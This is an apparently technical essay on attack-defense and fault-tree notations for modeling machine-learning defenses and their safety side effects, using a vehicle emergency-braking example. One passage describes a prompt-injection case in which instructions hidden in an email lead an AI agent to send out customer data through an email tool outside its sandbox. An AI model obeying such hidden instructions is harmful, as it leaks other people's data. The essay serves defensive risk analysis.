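# Modeling machine-learning defenses and their safety side effects in attack-defense trees

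## Attack trees, fault trees and attacks on machine-learning components

An attack-defense tree is a diagram of the ways someone could attack a system and the defenses against them. The attacker's goal is at the top, the steps toward it branch out below, and each defense is attached to the step it blocks. Security engineers draw these trees to find weak points and to compare defenses before paying for them. The technique developed from the fault tree, which models accidents, and the attack tree, which models deliberate harm.

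Machine learning makes these trees harder to draw. A model trained to recognize obstacles in camera images can fail because an attacker has tampered with the scene. It also makes mistakes when there is no attack, and some defenses against tampering make those mistakes more frequent.

### Fault trees

Engineers at Bell Labs introduced the fault tree in 1961 to study ballistic missiles (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees*). The analyst picks one unwanted outcome, the top event, and works backward to its causes in small steps. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's manual on the method, illustrates this with a dry faucet. Either the faucet is plugged or no water is reaching it. The analyst identifies these immediate causes before asking why no water is reaching the faucet, rather than jumping straight to a cause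 such as the water company shutting off the supply. The analysis stops at events that need no further breakdown, which are the leaves of the tree, also called basic events.

Gates connect the events. An OR gate passes a fault upward if at least one of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate does so only if all of them occur. A k-out-of-n gate needs at least k of its n inputs. *BFL* (2022), which presents a logic for reasoning about fault trees, includes the words "at least" in its definition, but the NASA handbook's table of symbols omits them, which could mislead a literal reader. A cooling system with three pumps that needs two of them running fails once any two pumps fail, so its tree has a 2-out-of-3 gate. This gate is shorthand for an OR gate whose inputs are AND gates, one for each pair of pumps.

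A cut set is any set of leaves that together cause the top event. It is minimal if it stops being enough as soon as any one leaf drops out. Budde and colleagues use a wooden gate (the kind with hinges) as an example, and their four leaves work equally well for accidents and for attacks:

| Leaf | Read as a fault | Read as an attack |
|---|---|---|
| a | The planks rot | The attacker cracks the planks |
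| b | The hinges are iron | The hinge alloy is fragile |
| c | The air is humid | The attacker has a crowbar |
| d | Enough time passes | The attacker is strong enough |

In both columns the wooden gate gives way if a happens, or if b, c and d all happen, which can be written as a OR (b AND c AND d). The minimal cut sets are {a} and {b, c, d}. The set {a, b} is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal because a is enough without b. Analysts usually look at the smallest sets first, because a set with a single leaf means one event is enough to cause the harm.

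Adding events to a cut set always gives another cut set. A plain tree of this kind therefore cannot express that something *prevents* the top event, so defenses need extra notation.

A fault tree covers only its own top event and the causes that the analyst considers realistic, as Stamatelatos and colleagues stress. Many fault trees are also not strictly trees, because one branch can feed several gates, as Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*. Simply passing numbers upward from gate to gate can then give a wrong answer, because the same event is counted more than once.

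### Attack trees and the two readings of an OR gate

Attack trees followed in the 1990s with the same structure, but the top event becomes the attacker's goal and the leaves become attack steps. In an example from *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025), the goal is to get a victim's PIN. The attacker can either steal the notebook that contains it or both intercept transactions and exploit weak encryption. The same paper notes that authors disagree about whether a leaf stands for an action or a subgoal. It helps to settle this before drawing a tree, because "has a crowbar" and "pries off the hinges" need different probabilities.

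As long as the leaves carry no numbers, the two kinds of tree differ only in subject matter. Budde and colleagues show that their structure and their minimal cut sets are mathematically equivalent. The difference appears once the leaves have probabilities, and it lies in the OR gate:

- For faults, the value is the total probability that at least one input occurs: P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).
- For attacks, the value is that of the attacker's best option: the larger of P(A) and P(B).

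Suppose a tree has an AND gate at the top, whose inputs are a leaf with probability 0.7 and an OR gate over two leaves with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. All leaves are independent. If the leaves are faults, the OR gate has the value 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.65, and the top event has a probability of 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455. If they are attacks, the OR gate takes the larger value, 0.5, and the top event has the value 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Budde and colleagues obtain the same two results in their own example.

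They give two reasons for the attacker's version. The probabilities of attack steps are very hard to know, and an attacker may pick the most promising route instead of trying them all. The second reason is more convincing, since a badly estimated leaf distorts a maximum as easily as a total. But it is limited, because an attacker who can try a second route after the first one fails has a higher chance of success than the maximum.

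Other quantities combine by different rules. If one attack costs €3 and another €7, an OR gate over them costs €3 and an AND gate €10. The rule for time depends on whether events happen in parallel or in sequence. Machine parts wear out in parallel, so in this scheme the mean time until all of them have failed is the longest of their individual times. A lone burglar who has to disable the alarm and then silence the dog needs the sum of both times. Anyone modeling faults and attacks together therefore has to specify which rule applies at each gate.

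### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The change is often so small that a person would not notice it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, class this as an evasion attack: the attacker leaves the trained model alone and manipulates what goes into it. (Poisoning attacks, by contrast, corrupt the training.)

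Finding such an input is an optimization problem. An attacker who knows the model's internals can calculate how each pixel should change to push the model toward a wrong answer. The attacker makes a small change in that direction, reduces the total change if it has grown too large, and repeats. Without access to the internals, an attacker can send the model many queries and learn from its answers, or build a substitute model and attack that, since inputs that fool the substitute often fool the target too.

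Attacks can be digital or physical. In a digital attack, the attacker changes the image data. Yamaguchi (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, notes that in a car the attacker has to get between the camera and the classifier and generate the altered images in real time. A physical attack may need only stickers on a road sign, so Yamaguchi treats it as more likely. Physical attacks are difficult because the pattern has to keep working as distance, viewing angle and light change. One well-known method makes a classifier read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists this method alongside attacks that use lasers, shadows and a sticker on the camera.

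In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four commercial vehicle models, using stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. These were hiding attacks, which keep a system from detecting a real sign. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle, 28 had no effect. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions of particular vehicles, so the low average understates the risk for those models.

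A likely reason for the gap is a memory built into many commercial systems. Once the car has detected a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past. A hiding attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, which corresponds to an AND gate. An appearing attack, which makes the car detect a sign that does not exist, has to succeed only once, which corresponds to an OR gate. Wang and colleagues calculate that the two success rates can differ by more than 93 percentage points. The memory acts as a defense against missing signs, though it was presumably not designed as one, and has the side effect of making phantom signs easier to plant.

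### Five defenses and four rates

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the model's training data. Input preprocessing transforms each image before the model receives it, for instance by blurring or compressing it, to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. Anomaly detection adds a separate check that flags suspicious inputs so that the system can reject them or react in some other way. Sensor fusion combines the camera with other sensors, such as radar, so that fooling the camera alone may not be enough. An ensemble runs several models on the same task and combines their answers, for example by a vote. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025), which is about network intrusion detection, names all of these types of defense except sensor fusion.

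Four rates describe how well a model and its defenses perform:

- Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unattacked inputs that the model gets right.
- Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still gets right under a stated attack.
- The false alarm rate is the share of unattacked inputs that a detector flags as attacks.
- The missed-attack rate is the share of attacked inputs that a detector lets through.

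Suppose a detector flags 10 of 1,000 ordinary images and passes 200 of 1,000 attacked images. Its false alarm rate is 1% and its missed-attack rate is 20%. These rates don't depend on how common attacks are, so an engineer can't work out from these rates alone how many of the alarms on a real road will be genuine.

A false alarm in this sense is a mistaken report of an *attack*. A classifier that reports a pedestrian where there is only a shadow makes an ordinary error, which counts against its clean accuracy. Both mistakes can cause needless braking, but they belong in different places in a tree.

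Robust accuracy means little unless we know which attack was used to measure it. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers repeatedly broke published defenses, including 13 in a single study, by designing attacks specifically for those defenses.

### The running example: emergency braking

The example from here on is a vehicle with a camera, a classifier that decides whether there is an obstacle ahead, and a controller that triggers emergency braking when the classifier reports one. The system is deliberately simple, but a US safety standard requires its function, automatic emergency braking, on all new light vehicles (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The regulator has since moved to give manufacturers two more years to comply (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency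 Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

The system has two top events:

- The vehicle fails to brake although there is an obstacle in its path.
- The vehicle brakes hard although there is none.

Needless braking can be dangerous because a driver following close behind may not be able to stop. The same rule from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, includes procedures for testing false activation.

Each top event needs its own tree, and the two trees have different shapes. The tree for a failure to brake has an OR gate near the top, because the failure occurs if the camera delivers no usable image, the classifier misses the obstacle, or the brakes do not respond. Needless braking can result from a single false report of an obstacle by the classifier. The controller must also pass on the order and the brakes must obey, which suggests an AND gate, but both are supposed to do so, and no part of the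 vehicle has to be broken. The NASA handbook gives the similar example of a drawbridge that opens because its operator gives the command at the wrong moment, which is a fault even though the bridge has not failed.

Defenses can cause faults of this sort while working as designed. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, according to Vassilev and colleagues, who regard some trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent. A vehicle with a less accurate classifier may miss more real obstacles in ordinary traffic, brake for more phantom ones, or both. False alarms from an anomaly detector cause needless braking if the vehicle brakes at every alarm, and if it discards the suspicious image instead, it may discard one that shows a pedestrian. So a defense can make a failure to brake rarer under attack but make either top event more common in ordinary driving, where vehicles spend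 nearly all their time.

A tree that contains only attacks cannot show this. Yamaguchi's tree for attacks on image classifiers is a careful example of such a tree. It gives each attack method a value based on its measured error rate and how readily an attacker could use it. It then takes the highest value among the available methods, multiplies it by the probabilities of the other steps, such as gaining access to the model, and weights the resulting scenarios. Many of these inputs are the analyst's own assumptions, and the test set held only 50 images, so the comparisons are more informative than the absolute values.

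For a system that classifies clothing, adversarial training raised the attack probability from 0.00105 to 0.00158 because one query-based attack became more effective against the retrained model. Blocking accounts that send too many queries cut the probability to 0.0000279, and combining both defenses cut it to 0.0000131.

By that measure, the combination performs best. But the tree yields only an attack probability and the minimum number of queries an attacker needs. It has no leaves for honest customers whose accounts get blocked or for ordinary images that the retrained model now gets wrong. If adversarial training had stopped every attack but doubled the classifier's errors on ordinary images, the tree would still have shown a perfect defense.

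## Choosing a notation that can show a defense doing harm

The notation must let a tree include a combination of attack steps and failures that causes the top event only when a defense is on. For example, a detector may wrongly discard the image of a pedestrian for whom the vehicle would otherwise have braked.

Defenses can't be modeled as extra leaves in an ordinary attack tree, because making a leaf true can never prevent the top event. *How hard can it be?* (2024), which uses attack trees to measure hacking campaigns, calls trees with this property coherent. Notations with defenses need some form of NOT, and where they allow it determines whether they can show a defense doing harm.

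### Attack-defense trees

*Attack–defense trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2014) assigns every node to either an attacker or a defender. A node can have any number of children of its own kind, which break its goal into smaller goals and combine through AND or OR. It can also have one child of the opposite kind, a countermeasure, which can have a countermeasure of its own, and so on. In drawings, attack nodes are circles, defense nodes are rectangles, and a dotted line leads to each countermeasure.

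An attack t₁ with a countermeasure t₂ means t₁ AND NOT t₂. Suppose an attacker puts up a pattern that hides an obstacle from the camera (b). The countermeasure needs both a detector that flags the image (d) and a controller that reacts to the flag (e). The formula is b AND NOT (d AND e), so the attack succeeds if the pattern is in place and either the detector or the controller does nothing.

Analysts can also give the leaves values, called attributes, and compute the root's value from the bottom up. Kordy and colleagues show this with three levels of effectiveness: none, partial and full. An AND gate takes the lowest level among its inputs and an OR gate the highest. NOT swaps none and full but leaves partial unchanged. If the detector is only partially effective and everything else is fully effective, the countermeasure and the attack both come out as partial. The rules have to suit what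 the analyst wants to know. An attacker who can open one door with a key can also open three doors that use the same key, but opening all three takes longer.

These trees contain NOT but still fail the test. Each step from a node to its countermeasure adds one NOT and changes the player, so in a tree with an attack at the root, every defense sits below an odd number of NOTs. No basic action may belong to both players. Switching on a defense can therefore stop the top event but never cause it.

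In an example from the same paper, a company hires a security guard, who needs keys to every room. An attacker can bribe the guard, overpower him or steal his keys, and cameras can prevent all three. In the tree, stealing the keys only cancels the guard's protection, which leaves the building as safe as it would be without a guard. In reality the building is less safe than that, because the thief now has keys to every room. The analyst could add the stolen keys as a separate attack on the rooms, but that branch would stay in the tree even after the company had dismissed the guard.

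Kordy and colleagues also offer a way to list the attacker's options as "bundles". Each bundle pairs the actions that the attacker must carry out with the actions that the defender must not carry out. The hidden obstacle gives the bundles ({b}, {d}) and ({b}, {e}). Bundles can't represent a side effect, because that would require a third part for actions that the defender *must* carry out.

### Attack countermeasure trees

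*Attack countermeasure trees (ACT)* (Roy, Kim and Trivedi, 2012) splits a countermeasure into two events, detection and mitigation. Both can appear at inner nodes as well as at leaves, so a single countermeasure can block a whole branch. Roy (2010), in *Attack Countermeasure Trees*, presents this placement as an advance over earlier defense trees.

Kumar, Guck and Stoelinga (2015), in *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees*, describe how the two events work together. Mitigation starts only after detection has succeeded, and the countermeasure works only if both succeed. If the attack step, detection and mitigation are independent and have the probabilities pA, pD and pM, this gives the following formula:

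P(attack succeeds) = pA × (1 − pD × pM)

With pA = 0.4, pD = 0.9 and pM = 0.5, the result is 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22. A perfect detector (pD = 1) would lower it only to 0.20, while raising pM to 0.6 instead would lower it to 0.184. This makes the notation useful for anomaly detectors, because their value depends heavily on what the vehicle does after an alarm.

But the notation fails the test, because if nobody attacks, pA is 0 and so is the formula's result, however often the detector raises an alarm. *Model-based Cybersecurity Analysis* (Enoch, Ge and colleagues, 2021) lists the measures that these trees support, including minimal cut sets, the cost of attacks and of security, the return on investment, and Birnbaum importance, which ranks events by how strongly they affect the top event. The only drawback of a countermeasure that these measures can capture is its financial cost. *DAG-Based Attack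 and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such notations, calls attack countermeasure trees "very similar" to attack-defense trees, and both share this limitation.

Kumar and colleagues model time by giving each step a random duration. In their model, an attacker with unlimited time always succeeds, and a countermeasure only delays the attack. This suits burglary or network intrusion better than an attack on a moving car, where the attacker may have only a few seconds.

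### The locked door and antagonism

A locked front door keeps burglars out, but it can trap the residents in a fire. Kolb and colleagues use this example to compare 14 ways of modeling safety and security together. It has two unwanted events:

- Trapped in a fire = fire AND locked
- Burglary = burglar AND NOT locked

This is antagonism, where the same measure lowers one risk and raises another. Kolb and colleagues define it more strictly, requiring that at least one of the two unwanted events always occurs because of the shared event. Their definition is too strong if read literally, because a locked door does no harm in a house with neither a fire nor a burglar.

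The example needs NOT because "locked" has to make one event more likely and the other less likely. Drawing "locked" and "unlocked" as two separate leaves wouldn't work, because a standard calculation treats leaves as independent. If the door is locked 90% of the time, the leaves would have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the calculation would treat the door as both locked and unlocked 9% of the time, and as neither for another 9%.

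Machine-learning defenses rarely cause harm with certainty. Adversarial training, for example, makes some errors more likely without guaranteeing any particular one. Bayesian networks, which connect events through conditional probabilities, can express this directly. Kolb and colleagues use two inequalities to describe antagonism in such a network, stating that the safety failure is more likely and the security failure less likely with the measure than without it. A tree can get the same effect by combining the defense with a failure leaf through an AND gate, so that the failure counts only while the defense is on.

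The 14 formalisms in the survey merged existing safety and security models, and none added a dedicated construct for conflicts between the two. Some could still express such a conflict indirectly, for instance with a NOT gate or a component that is always in exactly one of two states. The survey also found no new measures for the trade-off between safety and security.

Failure-attack-countermeasure graphs, which Sabaliauskaite and Mathur proposed in 2015, are one of the 14. The analyst starts with a fault tree, adds safety countermeasures, attaches attack trees to the failures that an attacker could cause, and finally adds security countermeasures. The graph covers both accidents and attacks, so a false alarm could appear as a leaf, but the graph would not connect that leaf to whether the detector is on. Kolb and colleagues think that a NOT gate would be easy to add. Soltani, Diale and colleagues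 point out in *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) that the 2015 paper also gave no formal semantics for the graph. Anyone using it would therefore first have to decide what a countermeasure means.

Later work added a gate for blocking. Arnaboldi and Aspinall (2022), in *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties*, use bowtie diagrams, which show the causes of an incident on the left and its consequences on the right. Their example is the Facebook outage of October 2021, which lasted about six hours. By their account, the security response and the remote repair excluded each other, because the response had disabled remote access to the servers and engineers who could have fixed the fault remotely had to go there in person.

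Adversarial training changes how a model classifies ordinary images long before any incident, so its side effects belong among the causes. Arnaboldi and Aspinall model antagonism on the right side of the diagram, but their conclusion that it appears almost exclusively in the response to an incident doesn't hold for machine learning.

### Attack-fault-defense trees

*Safety-Security Analysis via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2024) introduced a notation with three types of leaf, which are attack steps, accidental failures and defenses. *Safety and Security Dependencies for Gridshield* (Soltani, Ozceylan and colleagues, 2026) describes its gates, which include AND, OR, k-out-of-n and inhibition gates. An inhibition gate has an input A and a trigger B, and passes A on unless B is active (NOT B AND A).

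The gate is a convenient symbol for existing logic. It is easy to misread, because the NASA handbook on fault trees uses the name "inhibit gate" for a gate that passes its input on only while a condition *holds*. A tree that uses either gate should have a legend.

This notation passes the test because a defense can both block one branch and feed another. Suppose the top event is a failure to brake, and the attacker hides an obstacle by dazzling the camera with a short laser flash. A detector discards the spoiled image, and the vehicle decides on the next one. There are four leaves:

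- A: the attacker dazzles the camera.
- D: the detector is on.
- M: the detector misses the attack.
- F: the detector keeps discarding ordinary images of an obstacle until it is too late to brake.

The tree is (A AND NOT (D AND NOT M)) OR (D AND F). With the detector off, the only minimal cut set is {A}. With the detector on, the minimal cut sets are {A, M} and {F}. The attack now also needs M to succeed, but F alone can cause a failure without an attacker.

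Soltani and colleagues color the gates and connections that help the attacker purple and those that help the defender green. They admit that this can't work in every tree, and they too give the locked door as an example of a measure that helps both sides. In the detector's tree, D would need both colors. A leaf like this is a good place to start when reviewing someone else's tree.

### What negation breaks

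In a coherent tree, an analyst who doesn't know whether a component will fail can assume that it will, and the result can err only by being too pessimistic. For a defense in an attack-defense tree, the safe assumption is that it is off. Once a defense can also do harm, neither assumption is safe, because treating the detector as off hides its false alarms and treating it as on hides the attacks it would have stopped.

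For the same reason, adding a defense no longer guarantees a lower risk, so the analyst has to compare configurations, each with its own minimal cut sets. With n defenses that are either on or off, there are 2ⁿ configurations, which is 32 for five defenses and 1,024 for ten. The number is larger when defenses have more than two settings, as many machine-learning defenses do. For example, a detector with three alarm thresholds has four states, including off.

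Within one configuration, the tree usually becomes coherent again, because the defenses are fixed and only attacks and failures can vary. The exception is when a failure can itself prevent the top event, as when a failed camera can't report a phantom obstacle. The analyst then has to either list the events that must not happen alongside those that must, or leave out the failure's protective effect and accept a somewhat pessimistic result.

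Soltani and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small tree with two defenses. With both off, the tree has four minimal cut sets of two events each. Defense D2 removes three of them. Defense D1 lengthens the fourth from {C1, A1} to {C3, C1, A1}, because the attacker's route now also needs the failure C3, which disables D1. (They write that C3 disables D2, but that doesn't fit the cut sets they list.) Both defenses help here, but a defense in the paper's larger case study also creates risks.

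### Gridshield: a defense with its own failures

Gridshield protects a power grid from overload when many electric cars charge at once, and it involves no machine learning. A sender measures the load and, if it gets too high, radios receivers in the chargers to reduce the charging power. Gridshield is a last resort alongside an existing load-management system, which can have its own defense, a basic check for implausible sensor readings.

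The top event is an overload. Soltani and colleagues built the tree over several rounds with experts from different fields, and calculated the minimal cut sets for four receivers, three of which have to fail for the group to count as failed:

| Active defenses | Sets of one | Sets of two | Sets of three | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor checks | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
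| Gridshield | 5 | 0 | 32 | 76 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 32 | 76 |

A cut set with only one element is a single point of failure. Gridshield reduces the number of these from 12 to 5. It removes 11 of the original 12 but creates four new ones, including a software bug, a human error and an insider attack. The sensor checks, by contrast, create no new cut sets and only lengthen three existing ones.

The larger sets also come from Gridshield, because it can intervene wrongly if three of its four receivers fail. There are four ways to choose the three receivers. Each can fail in two ways, by receiving no commands or through a fault of its own, which gives 4 × 2³ = 32 sets. The remaining sets involve an attacker who sends malicious commands, which adds a third way for a receiver to fail. At least one of the three receivers in each set must fail this way, which gives 4 × (3³ − 2³) = 76 sets.

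Gridshield raises the total number of minimal cut sets from 12 to 113, yet the system is probably safer. The number of sets is therefore a poor measure of risk, as is any count that ignores how likely the events are. Soltani and colleagues note that requiring more receivers to fail before the system fails can increase the number of sets even though it makes the system more reliable.

Experts also rated each failure's probability and each attack's effort as low, medium or high. By these ratings, Gridshield removes three single points of failure that are highly probable and need no attacker. But the number of low-effort attacks that are enough on their own rises from one to two. With the sensor checks also on, one of those two attacks needs another failure to succeed.

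The analysis informed the team's decision about whether to allow remote access to Gridshield. Without remote access, the insider attack would disappear from the tree, and only two single points of failure would remain with both defenses on. The team still chose remote access because it makes updates easier, and they added further controls and monitoring.

Soltani and colleagues write that an insider attack would cause an overload only if the load-management system failed at the same time and there was overproduction, but their table lists the insider attack as a cut set on its own. Either the tree is missing a condition or the text understates the risk, and the number of single points of failure depends on which is true.

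The study also mentions that an attack on Gridshield could shut the chargers off. The grid would be fine, but people's cars would be left uncharged. This outcome doesn't appear in the tree because the top event is an overload. A needless shutdown caused by a faulty sensor wouldn't appear either.

### The same notation without side effects

The satellite study by Soltani and colleagues uses attack-fault-defense trees to model a cloud service that sends commands to satellites and receives their data. The Argentine company Ascentio Technologies runs the service. The top event is a failure to send commands or receive data correctly and reliably. The results table lists 22 cut sets and the defenses, if any, that remove each one. One defense, labeled "Seg", removes ten cut sets, while six have no defense.

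This table shows no defense that creates a cut set. The defenses may be harmless, but the table can't confirm this because it has a column for the defenses that remove each cut set and no place for cut sets that a defense adds. For instance, protection against floods of malicious traffic might also block a legitimate command. A table with one column per configuration, like the one in the Gridshield study, would reveal such a case if the analyst had included that effect in the tree.

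The list also contains both {HE} and {Pass, Uname, HE}. If HE is the same event in both, the second set isn't minimal, and removing it would achieve nothing as long as HE could still cause the top event on its own. This kind of error makes a defense look more useful than it is, and a reviewer can check for it quickly.

### Which notation to use, and how many top events

An attack-defense tree is enough if the worst any defense can do is have no effect. If detection and response can fail separately and there are figures for both, an attack countermeasure tree is the better choice. If a defense also affects the system when nobody is attacking, the analyst needs an attack-fault-defense tree or another notation in which a defense can contribute to a branch as well as block one. All five machine-learning defenses belong in this last group because they also affect how the vehicle handles ordinary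 images.

The number of top events depends on what kind of harm the defense does. The detector that discards suspicious images can cause a failure to brake, which is also what the attacker wants, so one tree can show both its benefit and its harm. If the vehicle instead brakes at every alarm, the detector still prevents failures to brake, but its false alarms cause needless braking. That calls for two trees:

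| Detector | Cut sets for failure to brake | Cut sets for needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Off | {A} | None |
| On | {A, M} | {F} |

Here, F means that the detector flags an ordinary image of a clear road. The table leaves out all causes unrelated to the detector.

The two trees have to share the leaf D, along with any other event that appears in both, so that switching the detector on in one tree also switches it on in the other. Otherwise, an analyst could report the low attack risk of one configuration together with the low false-alarm risk of another, even though no single vehicle could have both. Kolb and colleagues suggest something similar for bowtie diagrams, with one central event for safety and one for security.

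Joining the two trees under an OR gate, with "dangerous braking error" as the new top event, can hide the detector's effect. Suppose the detector lowers failures to brake from 3 to 1 per million trips and raises needless braking from 2 to 4. If the two never happen on the same trip, the joint tree shows 5 errors per million trips with or without the detector. But the detector has replaced two failures to brake with two needless stops, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each does.

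## Placing each kind of defense in the tree

An anomaly detector can stop an attack partway, adversarial training replaces the classifier, and a second sensor changes which failures must happen together. These effects belong in different places in a tree. To compare them, the analyst starts with a tree without defenses.

### The undefended braking tree

The tree for a failure to brake assumes that there is an obstacle in the vehicle's path. It has eight leaves:

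| Leaf | Type | Event |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Attack | The attacker puts an adversarial pattern on or near the obstacle |
| A2 | Attack | The pattern makes the classifier miss the obstacle |
| A3 | Attack | The attacker takes over the link between camera and classifier |
| A4 | Attack | The altered image makes the classifier miss the obstacle |
| A5 | Attack | The attacker blocks the braking command inside the vehicle |
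| F1 | Fault | The classifier misses the obstacle in an ordinary image |
| F2 | Fault | The camera delivers no usable image |
| F3 | Fault | The controller or the brakes fail |

Failure to brake = (A1 AND A2) OR (A3 AND A4) OR A5 OR F1 OR F2 OR F3

The minimal cut sets are {A1, A2}, {A3, A4}, {A5}, {F1}, {F2} and {F3}. A1 and A2 form the physical attack, and A3 and A4 form the digital one. In both, the attacker has to get the altered image to the classifier, and the classifier has to misclassify it. Jaal and Bahsi, in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, note that conventional attacks are often a precondition for adversarial ones, as A3 is here. Keeping A3 and A4 separate helps with placing defenses, because a better-protected camera link makes A3 harder but doesn't affect A4.

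A2, A4 and F1 all describe the same classifier missing an obstacle, but they need different values because A2 and A4 depend on robust accuracy under the relevant attack, while F1 depends on clean accuracy.

A5 involves no machine learning. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) distinguishes attacks on perception from attacks on the network and the system, such as hijacked controls. *Evaluating Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicles Under Cyber Attacks by Attack-Defense Tree* (Mollah, Wang and Fang, 2025) describes attackers who send forged braking commands over a vehicle's internal network. None of the five defenses affects A5, so a tree without A5 would exaggerate how much of the total attack risk they remove. *SoK* (2026) can serve as a checklist for other missing branches. It sorts 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception by sensor, processing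 stage, the attacker's goal and the attacker's knowledge.

The tree for needless braking has much the same shape, but with the opposite errors. The attacker makes the classifier report an obstacle on a clear road, or forges a braking command. On the fault side, the classifier may report an obstacle in an ordinary image of a clear road (G1), the camera may produce a misleading image, or the controller may brake without any report. The two trees share A3, because an attacker who controls the camera link can cause either error.

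### Detectors block a step

One question settles most placements: does the classifier still give the same answer to the same camera image when the defense is on? With an anomaly detector, it does. The detector only affects what the vehicle does with the image, so A2, A4 and F1 keep their values, and the detector fits an inhibition gate. If D means that the detector is on and M1 that it misses the physical pattern, the physical attack becomes:

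(A1 AND A2) AND NOT (D AND NOT M1)

*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) allows this kind of nesting, in which a further attacker action inhibits the defender's gate. The digital attack needs a separate leaf, M2, because a detector that recognizes printed patterns may be poor at recognizing altered pixels. If the vehicle discards suspicious images, the tree also gains the branch D AND F4, where F4 stands for false alarms that last until it is too late to brake.

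An attacker who knows about the detector will look for a pattern that both gets past it and fools the classifier, so A2 and M1 are not independent. Suppose 80% of an attacker's patterns fool the classifier and 20% get past the detector. Multiplying the two gives 16%, but the share that does both could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. It is safer to measure that share directly and give it a single leaf.

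The detector's position in the vehicle also matters. If the attacker inserts altered images between the detector and the classifier, the detector checks only the genuine images, so the digital branch gets no inhibition gate, however good the detector is.

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in OpenClaw, an AI agent that can run commands, handle email and query a database. In its scenario, a customer hides instructions in an email to make the agent send out other customers' data. A sandbox without network access stops the agent from sending the data with a command-line tool. But the agent's email tool runs outside the sandbox, so the attacker can use that instead, and the risk rating stays at 9, the highest possible.

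### Adversarial training replaces the model

Adversarial training produces a different classifier, which can give a different answer for the same image. This changes the values of A2, A4 and F1 at once, along with the corresponding leaves in the tree for needless braking, but the structure of the tree stays the same. The analyst treats the retrained model as a separate configuration with its own column of leaf values, and never mixes them with the original model's values.

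It is tempting to draw adversarial training as a countermeasure attached to A2 instead, since its purpose is to stop such attacks. Suppose the vehicle encounters 1,000,000 obstacles, and an attacker has put a pattern on 100 of them. Retraining reduces the number of attacked obstacles that the classifier misses from 80 to 30, but raises the number of ordinary obstacles it misses from 100 to 200:

| Model | Attacked obstacles missed | Ordinary obstacles missed | Total |
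|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Retrained, drawn as a countermeasure | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| Retrained, drawn as a new configuration | 30 | 200 | 230 |

The countermeasure makes retraining appear to reduce missed obstacles by 50, but the vehicle actually misses 50 more than before. With more attacks or a smaller loss of accuracy, retraining could reduce the total number of misses, but the tree with the countermeasure would still be wrong.

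Modeling the defense as a countermeasure also implies that an attacker could switch it off and face the original model again, which nobody can do to a model already running in a car. Adversarial training fails when an attacker uses a method the training didn't prepare the model for. That method may even work better than it did on the original model, and a countermeasure can't represent this because it can only lower an attack's value.

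### An attack tree with measured error rates

This happened to the clothing classifier in Yamaguchi's experiment, which also included trees for classifiers of road signs and of chest X-rays with pneumonia.

The root of each tree is the attacker's goal, such as getting a stop sign misread. Below it, attribute nodes divide attacks by type: physical or digital, made for one image or for many, computed in one step or several, and with or without knowledge of the model. These lead to scenarios such as putting stickers on a sign. Each scenario has two children, a list of methods for generating adversarial examples and a list of conventional attack steps. The attacker needs one of the methods and all of the steps. The attack probability is calculated from the bottom up:

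- Method = measured error rate × ease of use
- List of methods = the highest value in the list
- List of steps = the product of all values in the list
- Scenario = list of methods × list of steps
- Attribute node or root = the weighted sum of the nodes directly below it

Suppose stickers can be designed with either of two methods. One has an error rate of 60% and an ease of use of 0.7, which multiply to 0.42. The other has 40% and 0.9, which multiply to 0.36. The list's value is the higher of the two, 0.42. If obtaining information about the model has a probability of 0.1 and placing the stickers has a probability of 0.05, the steps have a combined value of 0.005, and the scenario has a value of 0.42 × 0.005 = 0.0021. With a weight of 0.1 for attackers who know the model, the scenario adds 0.00021 to the node above.

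Yamaguchi rated ease of use at 0.9 for methods from a public software library and 0.7 for all others. The conventional steps got values between 0.01 and 0.1, so each additional conventional step makes a scenario 10 to 100 times less likely. This largely explains why the results are so small.

A second calculation gives the minimum number of queries needed by an attacker who does not know the model's internals. It adds up the queries in each scenario and takes the lowest total. The road-sign tree, with seven scenarios and 68 nodes, has an attack probability of 0.0000539 and a minimum of 215 queries.

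For the clothing classifier, Yamaguchi compared four defenses and their combinations. They enter the tree in different ways:

| Defense | Change to the tree | Attack probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.00105 |
| Adversarial training | New error rates for all methods | 0.00158 |
| Making a substitute model harder to train | New error rates for attacks that use a substitute | 0.00104 |
| Making it harder to get query access | Half the probability for that step | 0.000538 |
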